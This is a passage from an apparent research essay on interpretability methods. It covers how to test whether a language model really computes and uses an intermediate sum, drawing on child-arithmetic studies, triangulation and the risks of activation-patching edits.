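| The model computed 21 and used it | 21 | 21, then 42, then 49; a slow first sum delays all three | A wrong sum of 22 goes with an answer of 51 | 67, even if the copies of 4 and 17 stay fixed | More than copies; follows the operation |
| The model took a shortcut, with 21 as a by-product | 21 | Any order; a slow first sum does not delay 49 | A wrong sum can go with a right answer | 49 | More than copies; follows the operation |
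| The decoder read copies or mixtures of the inputs | 21 | 21 readable as soon as both inputs are | A misread input changes both the sum and the answer | 67 if the edit also moves the copies, otherwise 49 | Copies: nothing extra. Mixtures: difference as readable as the sum |
| The decoder did the addition | 21 | 21 readable as soon as both inputs are | A misread input changes both the sum and the answer | 67 if the edit also moves the copies, otherwise 49 | Nothing extra for a linear probe; a language model may also read the operation |
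| The decoder worked back from the answer | 21 | 21 readable only once 49 has begun to form | Sum and answer always match if the later steps are reversible | 67 only where the edit also changes the answer | More than copies; follows the operation, because the answer does |

The readout is the same in every row, so a decoder that returns 21, however accurately, doesn't favour any of the five explanations.

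Every test gives nearly the same result whether the model merely copies its inputs or the decoder does the addition, because in both cases the model holds 4 and 17 but not 21. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to change the decoder, for instance from a trained probe to a lens not fitted to sums. She doesn't need to do this if she only wants to know whether the model computed 21.

It matters more whether the model computed 21 as a step or the decoder worked it out from the answer. Once 49 has begun to form, no single test reliably distinguishes these possibilities. An edit may give 67 because it changed the answer directly, and 49 may have formed some layers before a decoder could read it. Combining timing with intervention can help. In Claude Opus 4.5, the edit to 21 worked at a depth where the edit to 49 still had no effect, which would be hard to explain if 21 had been worked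 out from the answer. However, that edit used average states from prompts with different first sums, and such prompts also tend to differ in their inputs. Repeating the edit with the copies of the inputs held fixed would be a much stronger test.

### When agreement counts

How much a passed test is worth depends on how often it would pass if the model had not taken the step. Suppose that each of three tests passes 80 percent of the time when the model took the step and 20 percent of the time when it did not. The likelihood ratio of each pass is

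0.8 / 0.2 = 4

so one pass multiplies the odds in favour of the step by 4. If the tests fail independently, three passes multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A sceptic who started at 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance, would end at 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

Now suppose that all three tests depend on one probe. The researcher decodes 21, finds that it becomes readable before 49, and uses the probe's weights to change it to 30, after which the model answers 67. A probe that adds up copies of 4 and 17 could produce all of this without any step in the model. It returns 21 as soon as the inputs are readable, and an edit along its weights changes the copies. If this one error accounts for most of the false passes, the passes come together:

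| Illustrative | Chance that all three pass if the model took the step | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail independently | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 64 |
| The tests share one decoder error | 0.76 | 0.18 | 4.2 |

The sceptic would now end at about even odds, hardly better than after a single test.

The philosopher William Wimsatt used the same multiplication to argue for testing a result in several ways. If n methods each mislead independently with probability p, they all mislead with probability pⁿ. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, replies that good scientific tests are often not independent in this sense. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He repeated the observation with pollen from other plants and then with powdered minerals. Most of the set-up stayed the same, so a fault in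 it could have misled him every time. But the minerals ruled out the explanation that the particles moved because they were alive. Schupbach therefore judges a new test by which explanations it can distinguish. For the decoded 21, this suggests looking for an explanation that would still account for every result so far, and running a test that the explanation should fail.

Using different tools doesn't guarantee independent evidence. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent in the sense the calculation needs. For example, a lens and a probe use different mathematics, but both read a state that may contain the same copies.

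*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) turns this concern into explicit criteria. It requires at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Several statistical analyses of one dataset don't count as separate approaches if the same unmeasured factor could bias them all. The paper also recommends stating the likely direction of each approach's bias and, ideally, including approaches biased in opposite directions. An edit that moves the copies is biased towards success. If the researcher removes from the edit everything the value shares with the copies, the test is biased towards failure, because she has probably removed part of the value too. If the model still answers 67 after this second edit, neither the copies nor the weakening of the edit can explain the result.

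### Several values and several methods

Psychologists who measure personality have a related problem, since a questionnaire's scores depend partly on the questionnaire itself. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call each test a "trait-method unit" and recommend measuring several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method.

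Many tests failed this comparison. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of the child more than courtesy in particular.

A researcher could make the same comparison for 21 and 42. On each of many problems, she would record how strongly a probe reads each value and how much an edit to each value affects the answer:

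| Correlation across problems (illustrative) | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| First sum by probe, first sum by edit | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| First sum by probe, second value by edit | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| First sum by probe, second value by probe | 0.30 | 0.80 |

In the good case, the probe and the edit agree specifically about the first sum. The result is bad if the probe's two readings mainly rise and fall together, perhaps because some prompts are easier to decode than others. Merin's random functions exposed a similar fault.

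Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two probes trained on the same states can therefore show only that the readout is reliable.

### Sorting a model's runs

Siegler sorted trials by the strategy children reported and found that the min model predicted solution times well only on trials where they reported the min strategy. The same design can work for language models if the decoded values replace the child's report.

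A model could solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by adding first, which produces 21, or by multiplying each number first, which produces 8 and 34. Both routes then reach 42, so decoding 42 wouldn't distinguish them. The predictions differ as follows:

| | Adding first | Multiplying first |
|---|---|---|
| Value that identifies the route | 21 | 34 |
| What delays the answer | A hard first sum, 4 + 17 | A hard product, 17 × 2, or a hard sum, 8 + 34 |
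| Error if the identifying value is one too high | 51 | 50 |
| Answer after changing 21 to 30 | 67 | 49 |
| Answer after changing 34 to 44 | 49 | 59 |

These predictions follow from the arithmetic, as Groen's did from the number of counts. The researcher can therefore write them down before sorting any runs, which avoids circular reasoning.

### The design worked through

1. Generate 6,000 problems of the same form, with multipliers from 2 to 9. Give each a twin with a subtraction, such as (17 − 4) × 2 + 7 for (17 + 4) × 2 + 7, and write each in several wordings.
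2. Use 2,000 problems to choose the decoder, layer, token position, sorting rule and strength of the edits. Keep the other 4,000 for the test, with no pair of first numbers in common.
3. Measure how hard each operation is on separate prompts, such as "4 + 17 =" and "17 × 2 =".
4. Sort the test runs into four piles, depending on whether the decoder finds the first sum, the separate product, both or neither.
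5. In every pile, check the timing of the answer, the errors and the effect of both edits. Read the answer with a different decoder from the one used for sorting, and keep the copied inputs fixed during the edits.
6. Repeat the analysis with runs sorted at random into piles of the same sizes, with edits in random directions, and with an untrained copy of the model. As a positive control, edit a value that the model is known to use.

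The larger multipliers make errors more informative. If a model adds first and gets the sum wrong, its answer will be off by a multiple of the multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, half of all random errors would fit that description, but with multipliers from 3 to 9 only about 19 percent would. A clear result might look like this:

| Illustrative | Decoder finds only the first sum | Decoder finds only the separate product |
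|---|---|---|
| Edit to the first sum gives the predicted answer | 48% | 5% |
| Edit to the separate product gives the predicted answer | 4% | 39% |
| Wrong answers off by a multiple of the multiplier (3 to 9) | 60% | 24% |
| Extra layers before the answer when the first sum is hard | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Random sorting should make the columns nearly equal. Another difficulty is that the decoder may find 21 mainly on easy problems, and using several wordings helps with this. If the same numbers fall into different piles in different wordings, the researcher can compare the piles while keeping the numbers the same.

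For the edits, Merin provides a usable set of thresholds. A value counts as used if the edit produces the predicted answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random edit does, with a confidence interval above zero. It counts as not used only if the upper limit of that difference is below 2 points. Results in between are unclear, and a failed positive control means that the test can't be scored. The researcher can then fix a verdict for each pattern of results:

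| Result on the test problems | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The timing, error and edit predictions hold mainly in the matching pile, and the controls pass | The model computed the first sum and used it on most of those runs |
| The edit works with the copies fixed, but errors and timing don't fit | The model can use the sum; its role in ordinary runs is uncertain |
| The edit works only when it also moves the copies | No evidence of a sum beyond its inputs |
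| The readout follows the operation, but the edit counts as not used | The sum is present but not used at that place |
| The predictions hold equally well in every pile | The decoder does not identify the route |
| The positive control fails | No verdict |

Siegler's work with Jenkins suggests another prediction. When they gave young children problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one but easy with the min strategy, the children's observed use of that strategy rose from 15 to 65 percent of counting trials within two sessions. A similar problem for a model is (96 + 4) × 37 + 5, where adding first gives an easy 100 and multiplying first does not. A model may not choose the easier route as the children did. But if 100 appears on more runs than the sums in comparable problems, and edits to it work more often, copied inputs would be a poor explanation, because they are present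 on every problem.

### A readable value that seems unused

Suppose a lens shows 21 at "=", the readout follows the operation, and changing 21 to 30 still leaves the answer at 49. The researcher should first replace the whole state there with one from a problem with a different answer. If that has no effect either, the model isn't using 21 there. This happened with the country at the last token of the city question. The model may still use the value elsewhere. In each setting where Merin could check both, a value that was readable but unused at one token was used at another.

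If replacing the whole state changes the answer but editing 21 does not, the edit itself may be faulty. A useful positive control is to edit another value that the model is known to use, one about as far from the answer as 21 and about as weakly represented in the state. If that edit also leaves the answer unchanged, the failure with 21 is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use 21. If the control edit does change the answer, the model probably doesn't use 21 at that layer and token, unless another path in the model compensates for the edit to 21.

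Before calling 21 a by-product, the researcher should also edit it at earlier layers, in case the model had already doubled it to 42 by the layer first tested. If those edits also fail to change the answer and their positive controls pass, "present but not shown to be used" is a fair verdict. That verdict doesn't fit Ouro's hidden sum, because editing the sum changed slightly too many answers to dismiss the effect.

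### An answer without a visible step

In the opposite case, the model answers new problems correctly but no decoder finds 21. The model may get the answer without computing 21. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that models learn arithmetic as a collection of shortcuts, each linking a few input digits to one digit of the output. For example, the last digit of our answer, 49, depends only on the last digits of the inputs. Using only those digits gives (4 + 7) × 2 + 7 = 29, which also ends in 9.

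A decoder may also miss a value because the model holds it in a form the decoder can't read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens when Claude continued a text with a fixed line width. They also asked Claude for the first letter of the line's length in characters. The length was 46, and Claude answered F, for "forty-six". Numbers appeared at more positions than when they asked for the length itself, and replacing lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties changed the answer to S. Evidently, the model could put the count into a form that the lens displays when a question required it.

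A researcher could likewise ask for the first letter of the sum in brackets and check whether the decoder finds 21 before the model answers T. The question may change how the model computes, the same risk of reactivity as in asking a child how she added two numbers. Finding 21 would show that the model can form the sum and the decoder can detect it, but not that the model forms the sum when asked only for the final answer.

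One test needs no decoder. While the model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researcher replaces the states at every token between 17 and the start of the answer, at every layer, with those from (13 + 17) × 2 + 7. If the answer changes from 49 to 67, those tokens carry something about the first sum, though it could be the sum itself, copies of the inputs or a finished answer. If the answer stays at 49, the model is probably taking 4 and 17 from their own tokens late in the computation, as Qwen2.5-7B mostly did with its puzzles. The researcher can then look for the step at the position where the answer forms, but finding nothing there wouldn't prove that the model doesn't compute it.

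### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Models are easier to study than children in several ways. Researchers can run a model on the same problem with and without an edit, while a child remembers the first attempt. They can also check their tests on small models trained to solve puzzles that require a known step. The closest check Siegler and Jenkins had was a recording of children who counted aloud.

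A psychologist can compare strategies on a single problem because a child who solves 3 + 6 ten times may use three of them. A model given the same prompt ten times passes through the same states, so the ten runs count as one observation. To get variety, researchers have to change the numbers or the wording, and either change may affect the problem's difficulty as well as the steps the model takes.

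The lack of a natural response time is a bigger problem. Siegler's response times didn't depend on what the child said, so he could check the reports and times against each other. When one decoder supplies both the strategy label and the layer at which the answer appears, a single fault can affect both. Using separate decoders helps, but they still read the same states. In the sorted-runs design, errors are therefore the closest substitute for response times, because they come from the written answer rather than from a decoder.

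Models may also follow several routes in a single run. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin both through Texas and more directly from Dallas. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that when models answer correctly, the answer depends directly on the subject of the question, in two different sets of questions. Sorting runs into separate piles may therefore be too crude. One could instead predict that edits to 21 will have more effect the more strongly 21 is present relative to 34. The pile in which the decoder finds both values is also worth analysing, because a model that uses both routes might give an answer between 49 and 67 after the edit, or its answer might not change.

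### Why not rely on interventions alone?

If changing 21 to 30 makes the model answer 67, the timing and error tests may seem redundant, because they give weaker evidence about the same question and take a lot of work. Many researchers treat interventions as the deciding evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends using probes to suggest which values may matter and causal methods to test them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise treats a readout as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports it.

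It would be odd to rank a readout above an edit, but an edit examines a model in a state that somebody has altered.

 

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily that state can be one the model would never reach by itself. Suppose that all the natural states of one kind lie inside a circle of radius r. One state is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the centre. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result is (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

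√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

Both original states were natural, but their combination lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including adding average differences. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate dormant pathways that can produce the predicted answer, as in the network with three hidden units. Training the edits to stay closer to natural states reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the edits less accurate.

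Errors and timing come from unaltered runs, so they can't fail for this reason. They have other weaknesses, such as misread inputs, but these don't affect an edit that keeps the copies fixed. The result of an edit can also fit more than one account of what the model does. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which many algorithms could be matched to the same network. Algorithms that respond alike to one edit may still make different mistakes.

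Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind such claims. For activation patching, these include that the edit doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits and that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on its assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details for those, so they were very unlikely to find such a section even if it existed.

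Lin and Liu also ask researchers to explain how a conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In the example of the decoded 21, if the edit activated a dormant pathway, an answer of 67 would show only that the model can be made to behave as if it used the sum. The model's mistakes without the edit would then be better evidence of whether it normally uses the sum.
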